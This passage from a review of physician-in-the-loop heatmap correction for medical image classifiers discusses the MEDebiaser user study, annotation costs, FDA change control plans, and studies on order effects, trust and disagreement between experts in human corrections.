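| Physicians and the model give each other no feedback | Physicians can't see why a model made a prediction and can't correct it | Heatmaps, with new ones after every round |
| Schedules and skills don't match | Physicians want quick results, training takes time, and earlier tools were hard to use even after instruction | A simple interface with default settings |
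| Nobody reviews the model jointly | One earlier model had picked up wrong information because physicians used it improperly | Engineers check the metrics |

Physicians and engineers agreed most that medical knowledge is hard to pass on, and eight of the nine mentioned it. One physician described simplifying the medical terms and still being misunderstood. Outlining the finding with a polygon avoids that problem, because an engineer can train a classifier on an outline of pleural thickening without knowing what it is.

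The second problem is harder to solve this way. Physicians were already reluctant to annotate, and MEDebiaser requires them to annotate more so that engineers have less to adjust. This is worthwhile only if a few minutes of marking replace a much longer exchange of explanations and new versions.

The focus group was also small, and people may be more polite about their collaborators when some of them are in the room. None of the five physicians worked in radiology. Two were heart and chest surgeons, and the others specialised in ear, nose and throat medicine, orthopaedic surgery and traditional Chinese medicine. Chen and colleagues grade user research from level 0 (none) to level 3 (repeated feedback throughout development). One focus group alone would be level 1, but Shi's team also consulted experts about annotation tools and image rankings.

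### Who does what in MEDebiaser

The physician runs each round of correction and the engineer judges the result.

1. The physician loads the images, picks a network from a list and starts the first training run. The default settings mean that nobody has to choose a batch size or the number of passes through the data.
2. The physician looks at how common each finding is and which findings occur together, then chooses one to work on.
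3. The physician goes through the heatmaps for that finding, approves the good ones and draws polygons on the others.
4. The physician starts the fine-tuning.
5. Both examine the new model's results on the test images. The physician sees how many predictions were right and wrong, along with each image's heatmaps from every round, side by side. The engineer can open charts of precision, recall, F1 and AUC.

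The engineer's check matters because heatmaps can look right even when the model has become worse. Shi and colleagues give the example of overfitting, in which a model learns its training images too closely and does worse on new ones. A related problem is that a model retrained on new labels can lose what it learned earlier, as Luo, Yousefirizi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Physician-in-the-Loop Active Learning in Radiology Artificial Intelligence Workflows*, a review in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*. An engineer who compares recall for all seven findings would notice if the model had stopped recognising earwax, which a physician who spends an hour on foreign bodies in the ear might miss.

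But the engineer could also use these metrics to reject the better model. A sound correction can lower the score on an internal test, as it did for the sugar beet classifier. Images from another hospital or images without the cue could show the benefit, though MEDebiaser's charts don't cover them by default.

Shi and colleagues say the new arrangement complements the old exchange rather than replacing it. Physicians make the first corrections and can still ask engineers for help. One engineer in the later user study liked the idea of doctors trying their own adjustments before bringing him a problem.

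### Six pairs and one finding

Shi's team tested the system with six ear, nose and throat specialists and six machine learning engineers, paired at random. Three of the physicians had no experience working with engineers and AI, and two of the engineers had never worked with physicians.

The images came from ear endoscopy, in which a doctor looks into the ear canal with a small camera. Participants in the study supplied the dataset, which began with 12 labels and 3,252 images from 1,272 patients. The researchers dropped the labels with too few images, leaving seven labels and 3,084 images. This was practical for a short study, but the system was designed to help with rare findings, and the study could not test it on the rarest ones.

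Each session began with a ten-minute tutorial. The physician then described the dataset, looked for faulty heatmaps and corrected them, while the engineer watched. The two could talk only while evaluating the results. Everyone used the same type of network with the default settings. Afterwards, they filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview of about 20 minutes. Sessions averaged about an hour.

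The task was to correct the model on foreign bodies in the ear canal. The physicians reviewed 38 images, which had 49 labels because some showed other findings too. The starting model was right on 18 images and wrong on 20. The table gives the number of labels each physician marked in each round and the time it took, excluding training time. The last two columns are calculated from the rounds.

| Physician | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Total | Time per label |
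|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 in 177 s | 10 in 184 s | 13 in 300 s | 9 in 165 s | 9 in 200 s | 49 in 1,026 s | 20.9 s |
| 2 | 7 in 149 s | 5 in 108 s | 6 in 124 s | 7 in 137 s | – | 25 in 518 s | 20.7 s |
| 3 | 6 in 138 s | 4 in 85 s | 5 in 129 s | 3 in 67 s | – | 18 in 419 s | 23.3 s |
| 4 | 5 in 102 s | 7 in 155 s | 6 in 131 s | – | – | 18 in 388 s | 21.6 s |
| 5 | 12 in 278 s | 9 in 213 s | 13 in 305 s | 8 in 172 s | 7 in 159 s | 49 in 1,127 s | 23.0 s |
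| 6 | 4 in 84 s | 6 in 137 s | 8 in 188 s | 3 in 65 s | – | 21 in 474 s | 22.6 s |

Shi and colleagues report 23 labels in total for the sixth physician, but the rounds add up to 21. The discrepancy makes little difference to the time per label, which would be 20.6 seconds with 23 labels.

### Why some physicians took three times as long

The fourth physician finished in six and a half minutes and the fifth in almost nineteen, mainly because the fifth marked 49 labels and the fourth marked 18. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to drawing style, because the fourth drew rough outlines with few points and the fifth drew detailed ones. But the detailed outlines took only 1.4 seconds longer each, or about 70 seconds across 49 labels. The extra labels account for the other 90% of the 739-second difference.

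The number of labels probably depended on what each physician decided to mark. The first and fifth physicians also marked the other findings in the images, and their totals of 49 exactly match the number of labels on the 38 images. The third and fourth approved the heatmaps of correct predictions and redrew only those of wrong ones. Each marked 18 labels, close to the 20 images the model got wrong. A hospital would therefore save far more time by agreeing on which findings to mark than by asking physicians to draw faster.

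The pace also hardly changed during the session. Across all six physicians, a label took 22.1 seconds in the first round and 21.7 in each physician's last round. They did not speed up with practice or slow down from tiredness, at least within 19 minutes.

The study produced six corrected models, and MEDebiaser calculates precision, recall, F1 and AUC after every round, but Shi and colleagues do not publish those figures, so readers can't tell whether 49 marks made a better model than 18. The paper shows two chosen images from the first physician's session, one with a black object in the ear and one with a strand of hair, which aren't enough to judge how the model did on the rest. In both images, the heatmap moved closer to the object after each round and covered it after two. By then the physician had marked 18 labels in six minutes.

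### What marking costs

The six physicians together marked 180 labels in 3,952 seconds, or about 22 seconds per label. The estimates below assume the same pace for other jobs.

| Job | Labels | Physician's time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 corrections | 100 | 37 minutes |
| One label on every image in the ear dataset | 3,084 | 19 hours |
| One label on every ChestX-ray14 image that shows a finding | 51,708 | 316 hours |
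| One label on every ChestX-ray14 image | 112,120 | 685 hours |

Marking all of ChestX-ray14 would take one physician about 17 weeks at 40 hours a week, while 100 corrections would take about 36 minutes. This difference is the main reason to correct only selected images. However, some images have more than one finding, so 100 labels cover fewer than 100 images if physicians mark every finding. At the ear dataset's rate of 49 labels for 38 images, 100 images would take about 47 minutes.

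These estimates are probably low for chest X-rays, because pleural thickening often lacks the clear edge of a bead or a hair in an ear canal.

The marking times also exclude finding the faulty heatmaps and waiting for the model to retrain. Finding the heatmaps could take a physician more than 40 hours for the validation images in MEDebiaser's chest experiment, so ranking the images well could save much more time than a faster drawing tool. If each round of fine-tuning took five minutes, five rounds would add 25 minutes of waiting, more than any physician in the study spent marking.

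How much time MEDebiaser saves also depends on what it is compared with. Physicians in the study compared it with annotating a whole dataset. But developers can train an ordinary classifier without any outlines, as they usually do with ChestX-ray14. Compared with that, 37 minutes of marking is extra work, which a hospital would accept only if it led to a better model.

Luo, Yousefirizi and colleagues report that models trained on a well-chosen 5% to 50% of a dataset have matched models trained on all of it. At 22 seconds per label, labelling that share of ChestX-ray14 would still take 34 to 343 hours. The studies behind those percentages also aimed to reach a given accuracy with fewer labels, not to remove a spurious cue.

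### What the participants thought

Participants answered ten questions on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 was the most favourable. The engineers had only watched, but they answered the same questions.

| Question | Physicians | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement on label imbalance | 5.67 | 4.83 |
| Improvement in telling co-occurring findings apart | 5.17 | 4.50 |
| Easy to learn | 6.33 | 5.83 |
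| Easy to use | 6.00 | 6.33 |
| Likely to recommend or use it | 5.00 | 5.33 |
| Clear feedback from the model to physicians | 5.67 | 5.83 |
| Physicians can pass knowledge to the model | 6.33 | 5.67 |
| Helps physicians and engineers collaborate | 5.33 | 5.50 |
| Saves time | 5.67 | 4.83 |
| Reduces physical workload | 5.33 | 4.67 |

The ratings are good evidence that the system is easy to learn. The three physicians with no experience of AI projects also found it accessible, and one who had used a standard annotation program found it familiar. Physicians gave one of their highest ratings to how well they could pass on what they knew, which had been the focus group's biggest concern.

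The ratings are much weaker evidence that the corrections reduced bias. On label imbalance, the physicians rated the improvement 0.83 points higher than the engineers did, a total difference of five points across six people. With groups this small, one or two generous raters could explain the gap. The two groups may also have used different criteria. Several physicians said that the heatmaps moved towards the right regions, while two engineers said that the metrics had changed only slightly because there were so few annotations. One of these engineers expected a larger effect with more annotations. In other experiments, heatmaps have often improved when predictions did not, so the engineers' view is probably the better guide to whether the model improved.

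There was even less evidence on the question about co-occurring findings. Only two of the six physicians marked any finding other than foreign bodies, so most of the corrected models received no new marks showing where those other findings were.

The study also didn't compare MEDebiaser with the usual exchange between clinicians and engineers or with another tool, so the ratings for time and collaboration depend on what participants remembered of earlier projects. Five of the twelve participants had never worked with the other profession on such a project, so they had nothing to compare MEDebiaser with. The results also can't show that MEDebiaser reduces the need to talk, because the rules of the study kept the pairs from talking for most of the session.

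A fairer test would give the same starting model to pairs using MEDebiaser and pairs working as they normally do. The researchers would then record how many hours each person spent, how many days passed before the model was ready, and how well it performed at another hospital.

### What the physicians disliked

The second physician accepted that MEDebiaser requires fewer annotations than annotating a whole dataset, but did not want to spend much time on them. The fifth, who had spent 19 minutes drawing detailed outlines, said the work could become exhausting "both physically and mentally" with a lot of data. At that pace, marking 1,000 labels would take more than six hours.

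The third physician said that the images the system recommended did not always match clinical priorities, and would have preferred it to suggest medically similar cases. For example, it might group all the images of ears with a strand of hair, so that the physician could see whether the model makes the same mistake on each. None of MEDebiaser's three rankings groups images this way. Three of the six physicians chose the co-occurrence score, which can't rank images that share the same finding.

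Shi and colleagues suggest ranking images by medical features and learning from where physicians draw. If physicians often mark one part of the ear, the system could show them more images in which the heatmap misses that part. The team also suggests that software could draft marks on the remaining images for physicians to check. The team has not tested these ideas.

Clinicians are also reluctant to annotate partly because of pay and working conditions. Luo, Yousefirizi and colleagues note that current payment systems don't pay radiologists for labelling. They cite two observational studies in which radiologists spent 37% and 44% of their time in the reading room on tasks other than interpreting images, and were interrupted several times an hour. They also cite research linking frequent use of AI to a higher risk of burnout. Radiologists may not welcome a tool that adds another interruption,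 even if each mark takes only 22 seconds.

The review describes a workflow in which radiologists accept, reject or edit the model's output while reading each patient's images, so they don't have to open the images a second time. AI scientists then use that feedback to update the model. Shi and colleagues expect physicians to correct past images during time set aside for the task, which avoids interrupting patient care but requires a hospital to pay for those hours. Luo, Yousefirizi and colleagues knew of few or no commercial radiology products designed around this kind of learning, so few hospitals have to choose between the two approaches yet.

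### From a corrected model to one in use

MEDebiaser is a research prototype. For clinical use, Shi and colleagues would install it on the hospital's own network, so that patient images stay there, and run the fine-tuning on a server with a modern graphics processor. As future work, they propose connecting it to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), where a hospital stores its scans, so that physicians would not have to export images by hand. Luo, Yousefirizi and colleagues call the PACS a natural place to add AI tools, but note that adoption has stayed low because integration is complex.

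Engineers would test every corrected model on a hold-out set (images kept out of training) before anyone else used it. They would also record each version so that the hospital could tell which model made which prediction and go back to an earlier model.

The hold-out set needs to contain images that neither the physician nor the engineer has looked at during the corrections, preferably from other hospitals. The test set that MEDebiaser displays doesn't qualify, because physicians look at its images after every round and stop when they are satisfied, so those images influence the final model. If five rounds give five equally good models whose test scores differ by chance, a physician who keeps the one with the best score will overestimate how good it is.

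Luo, Yousefirizi and colleagues recommend collecting corrections while the approved model stays unchanged, then periodically releasing a new version. This limits the harm from bad labels, because engineers can find them before the new version reaches patients.

### The rules for updating an approved model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. A manufacturer generally needs new permission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining a classifier may well qualify. If every round of corrections required an application, frequent updates would be impractical.

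A predetermined change control plan avoids this. The manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies, and the FDA reviews them along with the device. The current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, August 2025), recommends that a plan have three parts. The last column gives an invented example for a company whose pneumothorax classifier relies on chest drains.

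| Part of the plan | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes and the expected performance | Retrain on 500 X-rays marked by radiologists to find more untreated cases, with the same purpose and type of image |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks set in advance | At hospitals that supplied no training images, recall without a drain must rise by five points and overall AUC must not fall by more than 0.01 |
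| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and how to reduce the risks | The model may raise more false alarms, so the company also sets a minimum specificity |

If the new model passes, the company can release it without another application. The company records the change and updates the product's labelling to tell users what is different. If the model fails, the company can't release it under the plan.

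Under the FDA's earlier version of the guidance (2024), test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from several sites that supplied none of it. This is stricter than the testing in most heatmap-correction experiments, which used images from the same source as the training set. The guidance also recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. The plan should state whether software or people will carry out each change, and whether every copy of the product will change in the same way.

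The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may propose another approach that complies with the law. But once the FDA has authorised a plan, a significant change outside it probably needs a new application. The agency can also take legal action against a company that sells a device changed in breach of its plan.

Some corrections would fit these rules well. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr's (2025) summary of the August 2025 version, a plan can cover changes that improve performance for a defined group of patients. Patients with an untreated pneumothorax could be such a group.

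MEDebiaser's workflow would be harder to fit into such a plan. A physician can choose any finding, mark any number of images and continue until the model seems good enough, while a plan requires the manufacturer to specify the changes and the required test scores beforehand. A company could still let physicians mark whatever they like if it decided in advance which findings the corrections may affect and which tests the result must pass. If each hospital corrected its own copy, the plan would have to allow for different versions at different sites, each with its own tests.

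Other countries may adopt similar rules. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators coordinate, has published guidance that aims to harmonise change control plans for software, according to the insurer Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

Plans of this kind suit a company that sells a product, but a hospital that builds a classifier and has its own physicians correct it is in a different position. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued that Congress should create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, rather than regulate them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated. Three experts supported the idea in interviews for *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, published by RAPS, a professional society for people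 who work in regulation. The FDA's own guidance is also likely to change, since the agency has made AI one of its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

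## How reliable the human corrections are

Clinicians sometimes approve bad heatmaps, mark the wrong area and disagree with each other, and training passes these mistakes on to the model. Most experiments with attention losses assume the marks are right. A test on outside images can show that a corrected classifier has become worse, but not whether the training method or the clinician's marks are the cause.

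### How a wrong mark reaches the model

Suppose a radiologist in a hurry approves a heatmap that covers both a pneumothorax and a chest drain. MEDebiaser would save the highlighted area as polygons and train on it. In the four-cell heatmap from the earlier comparison of losses (1.0, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2), let the first cell be the drain and the third the pneumothorax. If the radiologist outlines only the pneumothorax, the squared-difference loss is 0.36, and training lowers the drain cell most strongly. If the radiologist approves the heatmap and the saved mask covers every cell above 0.5, the loss is only 0.06. Training then leaves the drain cell at 1.0 and raises the second cell, which contains neither the drain nor the disease.

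Mistakes in the corrections do more harm when they follow a pattern. For example, a radiologist might wrongly approve the drain in three of ten X-rays that show it in the same place and that the network treats alike. The loss for the drain cell is then 0.3 × (x − 1)² + 0.7 × x², where x is the cell's value. This is lowest when x is 0.3, so the drain keeps some of its influence. A radiologist who always includes the drain would teach the model to keep highlighting it at full strength. Scattered mistakes do less harm because each affects a different region on only a few images.

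The earlier experiments with random shapes and brightness-based masks gave mixed results, but neither kind of mask resembles a clinician's mistakes, which are more likely to fall near the lesion or on something that looks like it.

### Correcting a box in six seconds

Pesenti and colleagues studied how good people's corrections are and whether the order in which people see items changes their judgement (an order effect). For example, someone who first sees a model do well might later approve its mistakes.

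The researchers recruited 713 people online for two experiments. Each person saw heavily blurred photographs, each containing one face and a box that an AI model had supposedly placed around it. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or click where it should go, and they couldn't change its size. There was no model. The researchers had placed the boxes themselves, so they knew which were right. They did not use the answers to retrain a model.

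In the first experiment, 359 people reviewed 40 images. 60% of the boxes fitted the face exactly. Half of the others covered a quarter of the face's true box, and the other half missed it. In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 images, and the second session was the same for everyone.

The table compares the boxes before and after correction. Each score is the average share of the true box that the boxes covered. The scores for the supposed model are calculated from the number of boxes of each kind.

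| Images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, easy | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Experiment 1, difficult | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Experiment 2, second session, easy | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Experiment 2, second session, difficult | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Pesenti and colleagues call the feedback generally satisfactory. That is fair for the easy images, but on the difficult ones the corrected boxes were on average no better than the originals. In the first experiment, participants raised the scores of wrong boxes on difficult images from 0.13 to about 0.55, but they also moved boxes that were already right, lowering their scores from 1 to 0.67. The instructions may have encouraged this by asking people to move any box that could be even slightly better placed. A hospital might get better corrections by asking clinicians to redraw a heatmap only when it is clearly wrong.

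The order of the images mattered much less. In the first experiment, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% to 80% halfway through the session, fell from 80% to 40%, or stayed at 60%. The clearest effect was on difficult images with a wrong box, where participants' answers overlapped the wrong box by 0.19 if the share rose and by 0.24 in the other two groups. A perfect annotator's overlap would be 0.125, because some of the wrong boxes partly covered the face. Seeing many errors early seems to have made people slightly less willing to accept later ones. They didn't seem to notice, since the three groups' average ratings of the model were between 3.06 and 3.13 out of 7.

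The effect on feedback quality was smaller and less consistent. Participants handled wrong boxes slightly better when accuracy fell during the session (0.70) than when it stayed level (0.67), a difference that Pesenti and colleagues say could be random noise.

In the first session of the second experiment, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. Participants then waited five seconds while the model supposedly learned from their feedback. In the second session, where 60% of the boxes were correct for every group, the three groups agreed with the model about equally often (overlaps of 0.63, 0.62 and 0.61), and the quality of their corrections differed by at most 0.02. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed. That would help correction in rounds, provided that clinicians know when each update happens.

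These results are only a rough guide to how specialists would behave. A radiologist knows far more about X-rays than the participants knew about their task, and MEDebiaser's physicians took about 22 seconds per label, compared with six for the participants. But the participants were judging faces, which are familiar to everyone, and each photograph had one right answer, whereas a vague infiltration may not. Participants did worst when the answer was hard to see, the situation most like reading a difficult X-ray.

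Expertise may not protect against order effects either. *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study in which first impressions affected experts more than novices. Experts trusted the system less after a bad first impression, while novices adjusted their trust to what they saw.

### Why earlier studies found larger effects

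Nourani and colleagues found a stronger order effect in their own experiment. They gave 110 students a search tool that recognised actions and ingredients, and asked them to check whether cooks in 30 videos had followed a set of kitchen rules. Some students began with rules about things the tool recognised well, such as carrots, while others began with rules about things it often got wrong, such as pineapples.

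Students who saw the tool's strengths first made significantly more mistakes about the rules, apparently because they relied on it too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated how well it recognised the easy items. Explaining the tool's answers didn't remove the effect. With or without explanations, students correctly predicted the tool's output about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but those given explanations were more confident.

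*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) examined how giving feedback affects the people who give it. The 153 participants reviewed three rounds of 30 photographs with boxes around faces. One group corrected the boxes and believed that the model was learning from them. The other only said whether each box was right. People who made corrections trusted the model less and thought it was less accurate, even when its accuracy rose from 70% to 90%. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that fixing an error makes it easier to remember.

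| | Pesenti and colleagues | Nourani and colleagues | Honeycutt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find a blurred face | Check rules against videos | Check boxes on clear photographs |
| Could people correct the output? | Yes | No | One group could |
| Who chose what to inspect? | The researchers | The students | The researchers |
| What the researchers measured | Corrections and trust | Mistakes and understanding of the tool | Trust and estimated accuracy |
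| Effect of order | Small, within a session | More mistakes when strengths came first | None found on trust |

The tasks may explain much of the difference. Nourani's students could save effort by accepting the tool's answer instead of watching the videos. Pesenti's participants had to look at every face, so they had less to gain from relying on the model. The situation in MEDebiaser is closer to the students', because approving a heatmap takes one click and drawing a polygon takes much longer.

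The finding about trust has since become less certain. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, added groups to the face experiment to separate the effect of making corrections from that of believing that the model learns. They still conclude that feedback lowered trust, but neither factor had a significant effect on trust in the expanded experiment of 107 participants. The effect of corrections on estimated accuracy also fell just short of significance. However, people who made corrections thought the model had become worse. Two of the four groups came from the 2020 study, so this was not an independent replication.

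In two further experiments, 144 online workers and 94 students checked whether software had correctly sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some also edited the words the software listed as its reasons. Editing the words had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues think this is because choosing the most relevant words is partly subjective, though the tasks differed in other ways too. If they are right, outlining a vague infiltration might affect trust less than correcting an obvious mistake.

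In both text experiments, participants believed that the software was improving even though its accuracy stayed at 80%. So a physician's impression that a model has improved after several rounds is poor evidence that it has.

### What explanations do to clinicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how explanations affect people's diagnoses. The figures here come from this preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

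In the first part, 623 lay people judged whether 12 skin images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten images and wrong on two. Participants saw its prediction and confidence, either alone or with one of three explanations: a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or text from a large language model. The table shows how much the AI's help raised or lowered accuracy, in percentage points.

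| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every kind of help led lay people to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and fluent text had the strongest effect. The heatmap made little difference compared with the prediction alone, so it didn't help them recognise a wrong answer.

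In the second part, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in each image without a list of options. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without help, and the AI's suggestions raised that by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was largest with the prediction alone (about 26 points) and smallest with written explanations (18), but the differences between explanation types were not significant. Physicians' confidence rose significantly only with heatmaps or written explanations. A heatmap may therefore make a clinician more confident without making the diagnosis more accurate.

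Wrong AI predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. That conclusion needs some caution because the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy couldn't have fallen much. Better evidence is that 320 medical students relied more on the AI when they did the same task.

Other studies of doctors disagree about how useful explanations are. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and found that half trusted false AI diagnoses. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis*, however, reports that explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) by 2.8 points compared with AI that gave none.

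All these participants were making diagnoses rather than correcting a model, but approving a heatmap requires a similar judgement, and correction tools usually show the model's answer first. When physicians in Xu and colleagues' study saw the AI's answer and a written explanation before giving their own diagnosis, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points. Across all explanation types, final accuracy was about the same whether physicians saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own diagnosis.

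### When experts disagree

Even careful specialists may mark different places. For the public LIDC-IDRI collection of lung scans, four radiologists looked for nodules in each scan, then reviewed their own marks alongside those of the other three. At least one radiologist marked 2,669 lesions as nodules of 3 mm or more, but all four did so for only 928 of them (35%). A model trained on one radiologist's marks could therefore learn to ignore a region that another radiologist would call disease.

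Experts also disagree about whether an explanation is right. Three dermatologists rated the explanations in Xu and colleagues' study, and their agreement (Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.42 for correctness and 0.37 for usefulness. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* that inconsistency between annotators gets worse as teams grow. Some of it comes from unclear instructions, as when the quickest physician in the MEDebiaser study marked 18 labels and the most careful marked 49 on the same images.

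Agreement can also be misleading. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a melanoma dataset in which 14 dermatologists who already knew each diagnosis marked the relevant features on 3,611 images. Knowing the diagnosis kept them from explaining a wrong one, but it may also have led them to find features that fit it.

Engineers have to decide what to do when radiologists' masks differ. Suppose two radiologists each outline 100 pixels, 60 of which overlap. Keeping only the shared pixels could exclude real disease, while keeping all 140 could include a drain that one radiologist outlined by mistake. Averaging the masks gives the 80 disputed pixels a target of 0.5, so MEDebiaser's loss would train the model to highlight them at half strength. Faruqui and Dubey's "stay inside" rule could use all 140 pixels and let the model learn which of them to use as evidence.

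*MAGI*, an explanation-guided learning method from 2023, trains on masks from several annotators and is designed to learn each one's habits. This could help if one radiologist always draws generous outlines, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the annotators make.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Shuffling the images is the easiest safeguard. Pesenti and colleagues recommend it against order effects within a session, but they didn't test it, and the clearest effect they found was a difference of only 0.05 in overlap. A hospital can still use ranking if the software chooses the 100 most suspicious images and then shows them in random order. Shuffling may not correct people's impressions of the model, though. When Honeycutt and colleagues balanced the order of the passages in their last experiment, participants still thought the software was improving.

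Using different annotators in each round would prevent impressions from carrying over, but it would be expensive, and Pesenti and colleagues' second experiment gives little reason to do it.

A second reader will probably catch more mistakes. If two radiologists each approve one in five faulty heatmaps and their mistakes are unrelated, both will approve only one in 25. In practice both may misread the same misleading image, so the benefit will be smaller. The second reader should also work without seeing the first one's marks. Marking everything twice would double the work, but a second reader could mark a sample of 20 labels in about seven minutes.

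The evidence for second readers is indirect. Expert disagreement shows that one person's marks are not a reliable standard, but neither MEDebiaser nor IMIL tested whether adding a second reader improves the model. IMIL's three residents each corrected a separate copy, but the test set was too small to show whether the choice of annotator mattered.

Repeating some images later in a session measures whether a clinician gives the same answer twice. A few repeats give only a rough estimate. If a radiologist makes the same decision on 16 of 20 repeated images, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Repeats also can't show whether the answers are correct, because someone who approves every drain would be perfectly consistent. None of these user studies tested repeated images as a safeguard, so the case for using them is based on reasoning alone.

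Images with known answers can catch mistakes that repeats miss. Honeycutt and colleagues excluded anyone who accurately judged fewer than 75% of either the correct outputs or the errors, which removed 3% to 10% of participants in each experiment. A hospital could similarly add a few heatmaps that engineers have deliberately moved onto a drain. The exclusions show that such checks can identify careless annotators, but not that removing those annotators improves a model.

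Clinicians could also commit to an answer before seeing the model's. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) presents this as a possible remedy for overreliance. Xu and colleagues' results only partly support it, because seeing the AI first made physicians more likely to follow it but didn't change their final accuracy. For heatmap correction, a radiologist would outline the pneumothorax on the plain X-ray before seeing the heatmap. Doing this for every image would be slower than one-click approval, but a sample of 20 would take about seven minutes. If the radiologist's own outlines leave out the drain but the heatmaps they approve often include it, engineers shouldn't train on those approvals.
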